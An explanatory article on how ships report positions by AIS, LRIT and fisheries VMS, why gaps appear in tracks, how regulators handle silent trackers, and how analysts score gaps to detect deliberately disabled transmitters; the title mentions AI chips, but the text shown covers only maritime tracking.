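# Ship tracking, vessels that go dark, and lessons for locating AI chips

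## How ships broadcast their positions

Ship tracking means following vessels using the positions they report and other observations, such as satellite images. Most of it relies on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), an open radio broadcast of a ship's identity, position, course and speed, often sent several times a minute. Governments made AIS compulsory on large ships to prevent collisions. But anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal, and fisheries officers, sanctions investigators, insurers and researchers now use it to work out where ships have been and what they were doing there.

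Crews can switch the transmitter off. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that publishes data on vessel movements, describes the case of the Egalabur, a purse seiner (a boat that draws a net around a school of fish). The vessel's track runs unbroken from port to the limit of the waters where a coastal country controls fishing, then stops. The signal returned 24 days later, and the vessel seems to have fished briefly before heading back to port. Global Fishing Watch concludes that the crew "in all probability" turned the transmitter off and that the vessel may have been fishing in the meantime, inside or outside the boundary.

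That conclusion has several steps, and some are more secure than others. Someone has to show that the crew cut the signal, since receivers may have missed it. Even if the crew did cut it, their reason may be unclear. Global Fishing Watch also describes boats that vanish on leaving Dutch Harbor, Alaska, and reappear a few weeks later. It thinks they are hiding good fishing grounds from rivals, because the authorities there already watch the fishery with aircraft, onboard observers and a separate tracking system. And a boat that did fish while silent may have held a licence to fish there. How much anyone can infer from the silence depends first on how AIS works and who had to use it.

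### Whose rules apply at sea

The law that applies to a ship depends on its location and its flag state, the country where it is registered. A coastal state controls fishing in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which can reach 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from shore. On the high seas, beyond these zones, enforcement falls mostly to the flag state. Whether a catch is legal can therefore depend on which side of a boundary the ship was on, so officials need to know its position. Fishing that breaks the rules, goes undeclared or is not covered by any rules is usually called illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing.

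Ship positions also matter for enforcing oil sanctions. The United States, the European Union and other governments restrict trade in oil from sanctioned countries, including Iran and Russia, and forbid their own companies to finance, insure or carry certain cargoes. Whether these rules apply depends largely on where a tanker loaded, and its track is evidence of that. The shadow fleet consists of tankers that carry sanctioned oil with obscure ownership, doubtful insurance or false registration.

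### Who must carry a transmitter

The legal requirement to carry AIS comes from the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a treaty administered by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. IMO adopted the requirement in 2000, and it had taken effect for every ship it covers by 31 December 2004, according to IMO's *AIS transponders*. Regulation 19 of SOLAS chapter V applies to ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight.) The latest amendment, IMO's *Resolution MSC.583(111)* (2026), keeps those thresholds.

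SOLAS lets each flag state decide how far the rules on navigational equipment apply to its own fishing fleet, and most fishing vessels are exempt from the AIS requirement, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*. National rules vary. The Government of Canada's *Navigation Safety Regulations* (2019) require AIS on vessels of 500 gross tonnage or more that stay on domestic voyages, "other than a fishing vessel". In Britain, the requirement depends on length. Under the Marine Management Organisation's *Automatic Identification System (AIS) for fishing vessels*, boats of 15 metres and over must fit AIS and keep it in operation, and the smallest of these have been covered since May 2014. A British fishing boat that isn't transmitting may therefore have broken the AIS rules if it is 16 metres long, but not if it is 14.

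Ships under the SOLAS requirement carry a Class A transmitter. Yachts and other small craft usually carry the cheaper Class B, which transmits less often and at lower power. This makes a fishing boat with a Class B set harder to track from space, even when its crew uses the set correctly.

### What a ship sends, and how often

The performance standard in IMO's *Resolution MSC.570(109)* (2024) lists several kinds of data that ships transmit over AIS. Static data identify the ship by its name, call sign, type, length, beam and IMO number, which stays with the hull when the name or owner changes. Dynamic data come mostly from the ship's instruments and give position, time, course, speed, heading and rate of turn. Voyage data cover draught, destination, expected time of arrival and, where an authority requires it, hazardous cargo. Every message also carries the nine-digit Maritime Mobile Service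 Identity (MMSI), which receivers use to tell one radio station from another.

The crew types in some of this by hand, and the typed data is of poor quality. *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), a paper that the EU's member states and several shipping bodies submitted to IMO in February, examined 2,115 arrivals at Rotterdam, Europe's largest port. Only 37% of the ships had entered the standard code for the port. The rest used more than 30 ways of writing their destination. Nothing suggests that these crews meant to mislead anyone, and an analyst who treated an odd destination entry as a warning sign would flag most of these ships.

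Ships report their positions often because a collision can develop in minutes. A ship at 20 knots covers about 60 metres in six seconds. The table gives the reporting intervals in the 2024 standard, which IMO recommends for equipment installed from 2029. Existing equipment uses nearly the same intervals, but a ship below 14 knots on a steady course reports every 10 seconds instead of every 12.

| Ship's movement | Interval between position reports | Reports per minute |
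|---|---|---|
| At anchor | 3 minutes | 0.33 |
| 0–14 knots | 12 seconds | 5 |
| 0–14 knots, changing course | 4 seconds | 15 |
| 14–23 knots | 6 seconds | 10 |
| 14–23 knots, changing course | 2 seconds | 30 |
| Above 23 knots | 3 seconds | 20 |
| Above 23 knots, changing course | 2 seconds | 30 |

Ships also send static data every six minutes. The same standard lists collision avoidance as the first function of AIS, giving coastal states information about a ship and its cargo as the second, and traffic management near ports as the third. Surveillance by coastal states is therefore an official purpose of the system, but engineers designed the radio link for ships roughly within sight of each other's masts. The limits of that design explain a large share of the gaps in the data.

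### Why satellites lose messages

Ships in the same waters must take turns to transmit. *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* (2025), an article in the journal of the Institute of Navigation, describes how AIS divides time on its two radio channels. Each channel has one-minute frames of 2,250 time slots, so the two together provide 4,500 slots a minute. A slot lasts about 27 milliseconds and, at 9,600 bits a second, holds 256 bits, which is enough for one position report.

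Ships' transmitters choose their own slots, without a central coordinator. Each one monitors both channels, records the slots nearby ships have reserved, picks a free one and includes in its message the slot it will use next. The transmitters take their timing from navigation satellites, so the slots begin at the same instant all over the world. The method works because radio at these frequencies carries only about 40 nautical miles between ships, so two ships 200 miles apart can use the same slot without interfering with each other. If every ship sends six reports a minute, the 4,500 slots in each minute serve 750 ships. When slots run short, a transmitter reuses one that belongs to a distant ship, so the nearest ships, which a navigator might hit, stay visible.

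From 600 kilometres up, a satellite's horizon is more than 2,600 kilometres away in every direction. A circle of that size holds over a thousand areas of 40-mile radius. Ships coordinate their use of slots only within their own area, so the satellite can receive several messages in the same slot. If, for illustration, 10,000 ships are in view and each sends six reports a minute, that makes 60,000 messages for 4,500 slots, or an average of more than 13 per slot.

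The effect on reception is easy to estimate, assuming that messages fall into slots at random and that a satellite can read a message only if no other message shares its slot. If *N* ships each send *r* reports a minute into *S* slots, the average number of messages per slot is λ = *Nr*/*S*, and the chance that a given message has no other in its slot is about e^(−λ). A ship that stays in view for ten minutes sends 60 messages, so the chance that the satellite reads at least one is 1 − (1 − e^(−λ))^60.

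| Ships in view | Messages per slot | Chance that a given message arrives alone | Chance of at least one message from a given ship in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 4.0 | 1.8% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.0002% | 0.01% |

These figures understate how well real satellites receive AIS messages. Ships at anchor send only once every three minutes, a strong signal can survive a collision with a weak one, and modern receivers can separate some overlapping messages. Two further channels now carry "long range" AIS messages meant for satellites. However, signals from the edge of a satellite's view arrive several thousandths of a second later than signals from directly below, so messages can also overlap with those in the next slot. Even after all these corrections, reception falls steeply as the number of ships grows. In the example, tripling the number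 of ships cuts the chance of reception from near certainty to two in three, and tripling it again cuts the chance to almost zero. A ship that sails from the open Pacific into the crowded East China Sea may therefore seem to stop transmitting even though it has sent every report.

### Other innocent causes of gaps

A gap is a period when no receiver recorded a vessel's position, whatever the cause. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) lists three basic causes: the saturation just described, poor or faulty equipment on the vessel or at the receiver, and deliberate switching off of the transmitter.

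Limited coverage also causes gaps in ship tracks. A shore station picks up ships only within a few dozen miles of the coast, and farther out reception depends on whether a satellite is overhead. In data from the Arafura Sea, between Australia, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea, Ford and colleagues found that shore stations received messages at about ten times the rate of satellites. Unintended gaps last minutes in shore reception, and from a few minutes to many hours in satellite reception. Many of the shore stations showed daily rhythms and were completely inactive at times. When a ship's nearest station fails, the ship and all its neighbours disappear from the map together, which is one clue that the fault is not on board.

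A corroded aerial, a badly installed transmitter or a loss of power on the vessel can cause gaps in its broadcasts. Ford and colleagues also found many vessels with transmitters set to report only at long intervals, such as once an hour, so gaps throughout the day are normal for those ships. Radio interference causes other gaps. Global Fishing Watch considers gaps of hours, or perhaps even days, not uncommon for purely technical reasons.

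The Egalabur's 24-day silence is long by comparison. Poor satellite reception is an unlikely explanation, because satellites had received the ship's signal without a break up to the edge of the zone and would then have had to miss it for more than three weeks. A broken transmitter could explain the length of the silence, but hardly why it began at the boundary and ended in time for the voyage home. The crew probably switched the transmitter off, but that inference depends on the length, place and timing of the silence together. A six-hour silence in a busy sea would not support it. Analysts have since built statistical tests that weigh such factors for thousands of vessels at once.

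### Who controls the signal

A ship's crew controls whether its AIS set transmits, how often and with what data, as Ford and colleagues stress. But ships under the SOLAS requirement are legally required to keep AIS running at all times, except where international agreements, rules or standards protect navigational information.

IMO's guidelines for the use of AIS on board, resolution A.1106(29), add an exception that matters more in practice. A master may switch AIS off if they believe that continued transmission might compromise the ship's safety or security, or if a security incident is imminent. The usual example is a passage through waters with pirates, who can buy AIS receivers too. The master should record the action and the reason in the ship's log and switch AIS back on once the danger has passed. In an area with mandatory ship reporting, the master should also tell the authority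 ashore, unless doing so would add to the danger. Nobody ashore has to approve the decision beforehand, and the log stays on the ship, so an outside observer can't tell whether a switch-off was justified until an inspector reads the log.

Most fishing vessels are exempt from even this limited duty. Global Fishing Watch writes that crews can generally turn AIS off without penalty, unlike the vessel monitoring system (VMS), a sealed unit that reports a fishing boat's position privately to its government. That is a fair description of the exempt fishing fleet, but it is too broad to cover large tankers, whose flag states can choose to punish a breach of SOLAS.

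New equipment will somewhat reduce the crew's control. In its 2024 performance standard, IMO recommends that each set have a mechanism that detects disabling and prevents unauthorised changes to the data. Only an authorised agent of the manufacturer should be able to change the IMO number, and each set should broadcast its own identification number. The resolution cites the shadow fleet as a reason. However, it is a recommendation to governments and covers only equipment installed from 1 January 2029, so older sets will remain at sea for many years after that.

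### Messages without proof of origin

An AIS message contains an identity number but nothing to prove that the number belongs to the sender, and receivers do not verify it. Spoofing, which means sending a false position or identity, therefore requires no code-breaking.

The standard remedy in other fields is a digital signature. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and any receiver can check the code with the matching public key. The type of signature engineers prefer for this purpose takes 512 bits, but an AIS slot holds only 256. Sending a signature with every one-slot position report would therefore at least triple the traffic on the AIS channels, which already overflow in busy waters.

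This is why there is interest in the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), a successor that includes AIS and adds channels with much higher data rates. *Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026), by researchers at the General Lighthouse Authorities of the UK and Ireland, reports a September 2024 sea trial near Felixstowe, one of Britain's largest container ports. The researchers broadcast an ordinary AIS message announcing a virtual buoy, which exists only on ships' screens, and sent the message's digital signature separately over VDES. Then they broadcast an unsigned fake message that changed the buoy's meaning. The ship's regular equipment accepted the fake and replaced the original buoy with the false one. The experimental receiver found no valid signature for the fake and kept the original.

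The trial showed that signed messages can work alongside the equipment already on board, in an area with heavy radio traffic. It did not involve ships signing their own positions. A signature proves which key signed the message and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the position is true. If a crew feeds a false position into its own registered set, the set will sign it.

VDES is being adopted faster than authentication. In February 2026 ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, issued a new edition of the technical specification (ITU, 2026). On 21 May the 125 SOLAS governments present at IMO's Maritime Safety Committee unanimously amended the treaty so that ships may carry "AIS or VDES" from 1 January 2028 (IMO, *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, 2026). The amended regulation does not require ships to sign their messages. IALA, the international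 organisation for lighthouses, buoys and their electronic equivalents, recommended in December 2022 that its members work towards a means of authenticating all data in their field. Its guideline on how to do so for VDES was still awaiting approval when the lighthouse researchers described their trial. A ship that fits VDES in 2028 may therefore be able to send signed messages but have no common scheme for doing so.

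### Long-Range Identification and Tracking

Large ships also report through a second channel, Long-Range Identification and Tracking (LRIT), which is closed to the public. Under SOLAS regulation V/19-1, passenger ships and cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages send their identity, position and the time to a data centre chosen by the flag state, normally by satellite every six hours. Ships with AIS or VDES that never leave the coastal waters within range of shore radio stations are exempt. A coastal state can request data on foreign ships within 1,000 nautical miles of its shore, but it has had to pay for them. In May 2026 IMO's committee approved a draft amendment that would make the data free to coastal states entitled to them, hoping to encourage use of the system. The draft goes to the committee's next session for adoption and would take effect on 1 January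 2032; the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama, all with large ship registers, reserved their positions. LRIT avoids the crowding that affects AIS because ships do not compete for shared slots, but its reports are infrequent. A tanker at 13 knots travels nearly 80 nautical miles between reports, so it could make a detour that the data would not show.

### Four things that look alike

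A gap, meaning a blank stretch or patch of sea on a tracking map, can have different causes, so by itself it implies nothing about the crew. One possible cause is disabling, in which a crew deliberately switches off its transmitter. Whether disabling is lawful depends on the vessel, its flag, the place and the master's reason. The phrase "going dark" is best kept for cases in which someone has established disabling or stated grounds to suspect it.

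A false report leaves no gap. The ship's track continues while the ship is somewhere else, or continues under another ship's name, so a search for missing messages will not detect it. Other vessels never broadcast at all, so they have no AIS track to search. A satellite image may show such a vessel in a place where no AIS signal was sent. The term "non-broadcasting vessel" covers both poachers and small boats that no rule requires to carry a transmitter. The Egalabur did broadcast, and its AIS data show a 24-day gap. Global Fishing Watch inferred that its transmitter was disabled, but what the crew did during the gap remains unknown.

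## How fishing vessels report to their governments

Many fishing vessels must carry a tracking unit that is part of a private vessel monitoring system (VMS). The unit sends the boat's position at set intervals, over a satellite or mobile-phone link, to a monitoring centre ashore. Unlike AIS, VMS was set up by governments to enforce fishing rules. The crew may not switch the unit off at sea, rival boats can't read its reports, and the skipper and the officials ashore have set duties when the reports stop.

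### The unit and its link to shore

In the United States, fishers buy their tracking units from vendors approved by the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), the federal fisheries agency. The unit finds its position by GPS and sends it through a commercial communications service to the agency's law enforcement office in near real time (Federal Register, 2020). The agency used to approve only satellite units, but since 2020 it has also approved units that use mobile-phone networks.

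The eCFR's *Vessel Monitoring System Type-Approval* (2020), part of the US government's online code of regulations, sets the requirements for approving a tracking unit. The vendor must lend the agency two working units for at least 90 days of tests, which may include trials at sea. Positions must be accurate to within 100 metres. Nine in ten reports must reach the agency within 15 minutes of leaving the unit, on at least 10 of 11 consecutive days. The vendor must encrypt the data and guard against false positions and changed identities as far as possible. The terminal on which the crew types messages must not be able to affect the GPS antenna or the position reports.

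The unit must also generate a specially marked report when its antenna is disconnected, when it loses the GPS signal or the communications link, and when it powers up or down. These reports give the immediate cause of some gaps in the data, which an analyst with only AIS data has to infer from each gap's length, place and timing. They don't show what led to that cause. An antenna may be disconnected because a connector corroded or because a crew member deliberately detached it.

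The EU's technical rules for VMS devices are in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2196. Each device must have its own serial number and, except on some small boats, be securely mounted on the vessel. New devices must be able to record a position at least every ten minutes. If the link fails, the device must store its positions and send them once the link returns. A satellite outage therefore only delays the track, though a loss of power still leaves a gap. This removes much of the uncertainty that surrounds gaps in AIS tracks, because an AIS message that no receiver picks up is lost for good.

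A unit's memory can cover a longer gap in reporting if it records positions less often. US units must be able to store 1,000 positions, which is enough for almost 42 days at one position an hour, or about three and a half days at one every five minutes.

Masters of EU fishing vessels may switch off the tracking device in port or at a landing site if they notify the monitoring centre first. When they switch it back on, the first position it sends must be inside the port area and within 500 metres of the last one sent before the shutdown, with an exception for small boats that travel overland. A boat that went out to fish with its device off could pass this check only by returning to almost the same berth, and it would still have broken the rule that the device must run for the whole trip.

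### VMS beside AIS

The table compares AIS with VMS under the EU and US rules.

| | AIS | VMS |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports | Anyone in range with a receiver | A government monitoring centre, which may pass them on |
| Who controls the device | The crew | The crew keeps it running; officials set the standards and, in the EU, must approve its removal |
| Interval under way | 2 to 10 seconds (Class A) | 5 minutes to 2 hours |
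| Protection of the data | None; the sender's identity is unverified | Encryption or other safeguards against reading and forgery |
| Reports that fail to get through | Lost | Stored on board and sent later |
| Silence in law | A breach only if the vessel had a duty to transmit and no valid reason to stop | Triggers set duties for the master; in some US fisheries it also costs fishing days |

AIS is far better at showing a boat's movements from minute to minute. A boat at 10 knots covers 20 nautical miles in the two hours that may pass between EU reports, far enough to cross a boundary and return. Regulators therefore ask for more frequent reports where the exact position matters most. EU boats fishing in a restricted area, or within five nautical miles of one, must report every 30 minutes. In the north-eastern United States, the monitoring system polls scallop boats at least once every five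 minutes on declared scallop trips, under the eCFR's *VMS and DAS requirements for vessel owners/operators*.

The difference in secrecy also explains why EU law gives fishing skippers a safety exception for AIS but includes none in its list of their VMS duties. Pirates with an AIS receiver can't pick up VMS reports, so VMS hardly needs an exception. The AIS exception is much like the one in IMO's guidelines, though skippers must report each use of it to the authorities.

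### What the EU requires by late 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2842* (2023) rewrote the EU's fisheries control law. Every EU fishing vessel must carry a tracking device, and member states must equip and staff their monitoring centres to follow vessels around the clock. Foreign vessels with permission to fish in EU waters must also carry a device.

The changes take effect in stages. The two detailed Commission regulations, one on equipment and one on failures, have applied since 10 January 2026, as the Irish regulator, the SFPA, told its fleet. Vessels must now report at least every two hours outside restricted areas. From 10 July 2027 the interval falls to 30 minutes, though flag states may allow 60 minutes for boats fishing beyond territorial waters and away from restricted areas.

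Small boats come under the rules more gradually, and the last date set by the European Parliament and Council is 10 January 2028. Afloat's *New EU Fisheries Control Regulations From January 10th 2026 Published by SFPA* (2025) reported that the Irish notice called for a working unit on vessels of 12 metres and over. Boats under 12 metres may carry a portable device that uses any available network. If such a boat goes out of coverage, the law doesn't treat the gap in reporting as a failure, but the device must keep recording and reconnect before the boat enters port.

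Member states can also exempt some boats under 9 metres until 31 December 2029. An exempt boat must return to port within 24 hours and not be subject to restrictions on fishing areas. It must also either work inshore of the legal baseline along the coast, or stay within six nautical miles of that line in its own country's waters and use only passive gear, such as pots and fixed nets. So even in late 2026, a small European boat may lawfully have no VMS track.

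### When the reports stop

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025) requires a master who notices that the vessel's tracking device has failed, or whose device signals a failure, to start sending positions by other means at least every four hours. The monitoring centre enters these positions in its database with a label that distinguishes them from automatic reports. A master who hasn't sent the positions must do so at once or return the vessel to port.

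If the centre receives no data from a vessel for 12 consecutive hours, it must notify the master or, if that is impossible, the operator. If the vessel's last position was in another member state's waters, the centre must also alert that state as soon as possible. If the same vessel has more than three such gaps in a calendar year, the flag state must have the device thoroughly checked and investigate whether anyone tampered with it.

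Once in port, the vessel must stay until the flag state's authorities confirm that the device works. They may let it leave for a repair or, in exceptional cases, because the repair is delayed, as long as the master keeps sending positions. Foreign vessels in EU waters must send the coastal state the same reports every four hours, and must leave those waters if they don't.

The 12-hour limit predates the current law and appeared in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 404/2011* (2011), along with the threshold of three silences a year. At today's two-hour interval, 12 hours means about six missing reports. After July 2027 it will mean 24 for a boat on the 30-minute schedule. A boat at 10 knots could travel 120 nautical miles in 12 hours. A centre can query a silence sooner, and the master's duty starts as soon as he detects the fault, but more frequent reports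 won't by themselves require officials to act sooner.

US rules give the enforcement office more discretion. Under one set of federal rules on the eCFR, the owner or operator of a vessel with a faulty tracking unit must contact the office immediately and follow its instructions, which may be to report positions manually or return to port. A federal rule reproduced by FindLaw requires Atlantic vessels that fish for migratory species such as tuna and swordfish to report every hour, day and night. If they fish where their unit has no coverage, they are in violation, whereas a 10-metre European boat would not be.

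### Reporting to a regional body

Groups of countries jointly manage some fisheries on the high seas. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) runs its own VMS for the high seas in its area. WCPFC's *MTU activation* explains that vessels report to this VMS directly or through the system of the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency, which serves the region's island states. The Commission therefore gets positions that would otherwise stay with the flag state.

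When a vessel's automatic reporting fails, WCPFC's *CMM 2014-02 9a VMS SSPs 5.4* requires the flag state to make the vessel report manually every six hours. Each report gives the vessel's identity, the time, its position and whether it is fishing, searching, in transit or transferring catch. In exceptional circumstances, such as a satellite malfunction, the flag state can extend manual reporting by 15 days, during which the vessel must report every four hours (WCPFC, 2018).

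VMS exists so that officials need not rely on the skipper's account of where the boat was. When the unit fails and the skipper reports positions manually, they have to rely on that account again, and a false position typed by hand looks the same as a true one. The WCPFC recognises some of this risk and bars purse seiners from operating under manual reporting during the months when it restricts fishing around floating objects that attract tuna. But it does not direct a vessel to port until its secretariat has tried every reasonable way to restore the automatic signal.

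That effort can also reveal where the fault lies. Under WCPFC's *VMS Reporting Requirement Guidelines*, if the vessel is still reporting successfully to its flag state or to a regional system, the hardware on board works, and the secretariat looks for the problem in the connection to its own system. WCPFC's *Updating vessel reporting status in VRST* describes an online tool in which members explain other silences, and which keeps an auditable trail of their explanations. A missing vessel may be in port, outside the Commission's area or inside its own country's zone, none of which involves disabling the tracking unit.

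Sometimes a dispute ashore stops a vessel's data from reaching the government. In England, boats under 12 metres must carry an inshore version of VMS as a condition of their licence. One supplier, Succorfish, stopped forwarding data from its devices to the UK's central system, so every boat using them could disappear from the official map even if its skipper followed the rules. In January 2026 the Marine Management Organisation (MMO) had still not reached an agreement with the company. In *I-VMS licence condition requirements for under-12 metre fishing vessels registered in England*, the MMO acknowledged that the fishermen were in a difficult position and promised a measured approach.

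### What silence can cost

Fisheries regulators in the north-eastern United States limit fishing partly by giving vessels an allowance of days at sea, which they use up while out fishing. Under the federal rules, if a vessel's VMS unit fails to send its hourly signal, the agency counts the silent period against that allowance, so a 36-hour silence uses up a day and a half.

The owner can rebut this presumption by showing that, more likely than not, the failure was an unavoidable malfunction or disruption and happened while the vessel was properly declared out of the fishery or was not at sea. A genuine breakdown during a declared fishing trip therefore does not rebut the presumption, though it usually adds no days to the vessel's total, because those days were already being counted.

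This rule removes one motive for disabling a tracker. A skipper can't save fishing days by going silent, because silent time counts against the allowance just as reported time does. The owner, who is better placed than the agency to know what the boat was doing, has to provide the proof. But the rule doesn't discourage a skipper from going silent to hide where the boat fished. An hour in a closed area uses as much of the allowance as an hour in an open one, so officials still need other evidence, and a separate ban on tampering, to deal with boats that hide their location.

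Shifting the burden to the owner is fair only if the equipment is reliable. In a 2014 proposed rule, reproduced by Jurist, the federal government said one reason for strict approval of units was that it could then hold fishers responsible for anomalies not caused by faults in the unit or its communications service. Under the current rules, the vendor must supply expert support if the agency needs it to establish a case, because a judge may examine the technology's error rates, testing and general acceptance in the industry.

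### Who sees the data

A VMS can work perfectly and still fail to stop illegal fishing, because the government that receives the positions may not act on them. That government is the flag state, which may have little interest in policing its fleet off another country's coast. The coastal state has a stronger interest in enforcement but may not have the data.

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, identify the places where fishing boats most often seem to disable AIS. Three of these hot spots, in the north-west Pacific and next to the zones of Argentina and West African countries, are mostly due to fleets fishing far from home. Local authorities there probably have no access to the vessels' VMS data. Welch and colleagues infer this from the tight restrictions that governments place on VMS data, and they have no count of which states share which data.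 A fourth hot spot lies off Alaska, where US authorities can still follow the trawlers by VMS, so a gap in AIS matters much less to them than to the other coastal states.

Governments have good reasons to keep VMS data from the public. A skipper's knowledge of where the fish are is worth money, and rivals could get it for free from a live map. Welch and colleagues find signs that trawlers and tuna boats disable AIS for this reason, and that some tuna boats also do so to avoid pirates. If VMS were public, honest crews would have the same reasons to interfere with it. Confidentiality makes it easier to require that the unit stay on all the time. US law requires vendors to protect fishers' confidential information. EU states must keep VMS data for at least three years and ensure that only official users, including scientists where appropriate, use it.

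When positions are kept secret, outsiders can't check whether the government did its job. If officials ignore a boat in a closed area, no journalist or conservation group will see the track. Publishing positions after a delay would partly address this, since old positions are less useful to rivals and useless to pirates. It would still reveal fishing grounds that are good every year.

These arguments give little reason to keep the data from a coastal state's fisheries officers, who are neither competitors nor pirates and need the positions to enforce their own law. Within the EU, when a French boat enters Irish waters, the French monitoring centre must automatically forward its positions to the Irish one and give access to the stored record on request. But EU countries must share positions with a non-member country or a regional fisheries body only where an agreement or that body's rules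 provide for it. Similarly, the WCPFC's VMS standards cover the high seas and leave monitoring in national waters to each coastal state. A coastal state outside such arrangements has to ask the flag state for the track or find the boat by other means.

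## Telling a switched-off transmitter from a lost signal

A coastal state without access to a foreign boat's VMS data may still have the boat's AIS track, with its gaps. To judge whether a gap was deliberate, the state's analysts need to know how often receivers normally detect that kind of vessel at that place and time. A six-hour gap is unusual where receivers normally detect a ship every few minutes, but not where they detect one only twice a day.

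A fixed limit on the length of a gap ignores the fact that a ship can report on schedule without anyone receiving its messages. *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026), for example, marks an anomaly whenever the time between two messages exceeds the expected reporting interval, and treats very large gaps as critical indicators of a "Dark Ship". *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (Bernabé, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2023) describes a sample of ship tracks that Norwegian satellites recorded in January 2020. Half the intervals between consecutive messages were under a minute, but one in twenty was over an hour.

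A single limit also would not suit every sea. Early AIS satellites performed poorly over busy waters such as the Gulf of Mexico, according to *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part I* (2020), so a limit chosen for the empty South Pacific would produce false alarms in the Gulf.

### A score for silent hours

Ford and colleagues estimated the expected reception in the Arafura Sea in September 2014. Their data covered more than 400 vessels and 2,000 vessel-days. For each vessel and day, they counted the hours in which receivers picked up at least one message. They then fitted a generalised additive model, a form of regression that can follow smooth curves and surfaces instead of straight lines. The model estimates the probability *p* that receivers will pick up a vessel in any one hour, given its latitude, longitude and the day. Where data are thin, the model draws on neighbouring waters,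 so a single unusual ship doesn't determine the estimate there.

The score for a gap of *L* silent hours is *p*(1 − *p*)^*L*, where *p* is the chance of picking up the ship in a given hour. The factor (1 − *p*)^*L* is the chance of missing it *L* times in a row, and the extra *p* is the chance of picking it up in the hour that ends the gap. A lower score makes the gap more suspicious.

For a 12-hour gap where reception is good and *p* is 0.8, the score is about 3 in a billion, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Where *p* is 0.1, the score is about 0.03. Ford and colleagues classed gaps scoring below 0.05 as high risk, so the gap counts as high risk in both cases.

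The second result is misleading. In statistics, 0.05 is a common cut-off for tail probabilities, meaning the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, but the score is the chance of a gap of exactly 12 hours. Any exact length is improbable when many lengths are possible, just as 1,000 tosses of a fair coin have only a 2.5% chance of giving exactly 500 heads, the most likely number. The tail probability here is (1 − *p*)^12, the chance of 12 or more silent hours, which is 0.28 when *p* is 0.1. Over a 30-day month, receivers would pick up such a ship in about 72 of the 720 hours, and 28% of those would be followed by a silence of 12 hours or more. A ship that never switched off its transmitter would therefore have about 20 long gaps a month.

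| Chance of reception in any one hour (*p*) | Chance of 12 or more silent hours | Score for a 12-hour gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.000000004 | 0.000000003 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.009 |

In the last row, receivers hardly ever pick up a ship, so a 12-hour silence is close to certain, yet it scores as more suspicious than the same silence where reception is ten times better. No value of *p* can raise the score of a gap of seven hours or more above 0.05, so applying the cut-off to the raw score flags every such gap, wherever it occurs, along with some shorter ones. This brings back the fixed limit that the model was meant to replace. Using (1 − *p*)^*L* as the test would fix the problem. The ranking of gaps is still useful where reception is good, because there the score and the tail probability almost agree.

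Even the tail probability assumes that each hour is independent of the one before. But a receiver that fails at noon will probably still be down at one o'clock, and satellites pass on a timetable. Long innocent gaps are therefore more common than the formula implies, so "3 in a billion" is too low.

Ford and colleagues also divide each gap's score by the average score of all the same vessel's gaps, to allow for poor equipment. For example, a vessel in good reception (*p* = 0.8) might have nine gaps of one hour and one of 12 hours. The short gaps score 0.16 each, and the long one stands out because its score is about 40 million times lower than the vessel's average. If all ten gaps last 12 hours, they all equal the average and none stands out. That is the right result for a vessel with a bad aerial, but the method would also miss a crew that switches off its transmitter every night, which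 is a reason to look at the raw scores as well.

To test the model, Ford and colleagues randomly chose a third of the vessels and inserted artificial gaps of 1 to 18 hours in their records, once every one to five days. They ran each combination 100 times and measured how far the altered vessels rose in the list of suspects. The average rise was between 25 and 80 places, and the model responded most strongly to gaps of 10 to 12 hours. Their abstract describes the model as sensitive to frequent gaps as short as one hour, but their results show a weaker response to short gaps. They welcome the weaker response because many ships had transmitters that reported only hourly. The simulations show that the model responds to missing data, but they can't show why data went missing from real ships. They also stop at 18 hours, while the real gaps classed as high risk had a median length of around 36 hours.

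### Rules for the open ocean

To map where the world's fishing fleets disable their transmitters, Welch and colleagues first discarded the gaps that were hardest to interpret. They then applied a rule based on how well satellites had been receiving the vessel's signal just before the gap. Global Fishing Watch's *Gaps*, the documentation for its public data on the subject, lists the four resulting conditions.

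| Condition | Innocent gaps it screens out |
|---|---|
| The gap lasts at least 12 hours | Waits between satellite passes |
| It starts at least 50 nautical miles from shore | Interference in crowded coastal waters, and signals lost as ships leave the range of shore stations |
| Satellites receive, on average, more than 10 positions a day from each vessel in the area | Silences in places where satellites often miss ships |
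| Satellites received at least 14 positions from this vessel in the 12 hours before the gap | Silences of vessels that satellites were already receiving badly |

The 12-hour minimum comes from the satellites' orbits. The number of satellites overhead varies greatly from hour to hour, and a typical satellite takes about half a day to cover the same place again. The 50-mile limit is roughly the maximum range of shore stations, and over 99% of the messages Global Fishing Watch gets from these stations come from within that limit.

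The last condition is the most demanding. An average of 10 positions a day is five in 12 hours. If messages arrived at random at that rate, a ship with its transmitter on would go 12 hours without being received about 0.7% of the time, which adds up to many gaps in a fleet of thousands. At 14 positions per 12 hours, the chance falls below one in a million. The true chances are higher because real messages arrive in bursts as satellites pass, but requiring 14 positions leaves far more room for error. The Egalabur's 24-day silence, which followed an unbroken track, looks like the kind of gap these rules are meant to keep.

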